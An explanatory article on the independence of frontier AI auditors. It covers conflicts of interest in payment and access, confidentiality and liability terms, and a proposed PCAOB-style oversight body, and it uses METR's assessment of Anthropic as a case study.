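An auditor may go easy on the company that pays it. Before the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, auditors had come to depend on a few large clients, and Brundage and colleagues cite both cases as warnings. They say payment must not depend on an audit's result, lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and people who move between the auditor and the company should have to wait before working on an audit.

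Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. Under a 10% limit, an auditor that charged one AI company $1 million for an audit would need an annual income of at least $10 million. Few specialist auditors may be that large, and they have only a handful of leading AI companies to serve. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI auditors may have to be higher, but they also want a way to pay auditors that doesn't rely on the companies being audited.

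METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 11-week assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to come back, and an auditor who wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that it can resist this pressure, and Anthropic gave it deeper access afterwards.

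Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Proposals for more auditing can involve a similar conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all have more work or influence if companies adopted the paper's recommendations. Many of those recommendations would also restrict auditors, so self-interest does not fully explain them.

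Confidentiality terms need to protect secrets without letting a company hide unfavourable findings. An auditor that leaks model weights or private conversations should face legal liability and lose its professional standing. But if the liability is too broad, an auditor may avoid publishing anything a company could call confidential. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices, as long as victims of careless work can still hold someone responsible. They also favour standard contracts, so that companies can't seek out auditors that accept weaker terms.

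After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors' work and punish bad practice. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, that body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. If one had existed in November 2026, it could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment and told the public whether the redactions were justified.
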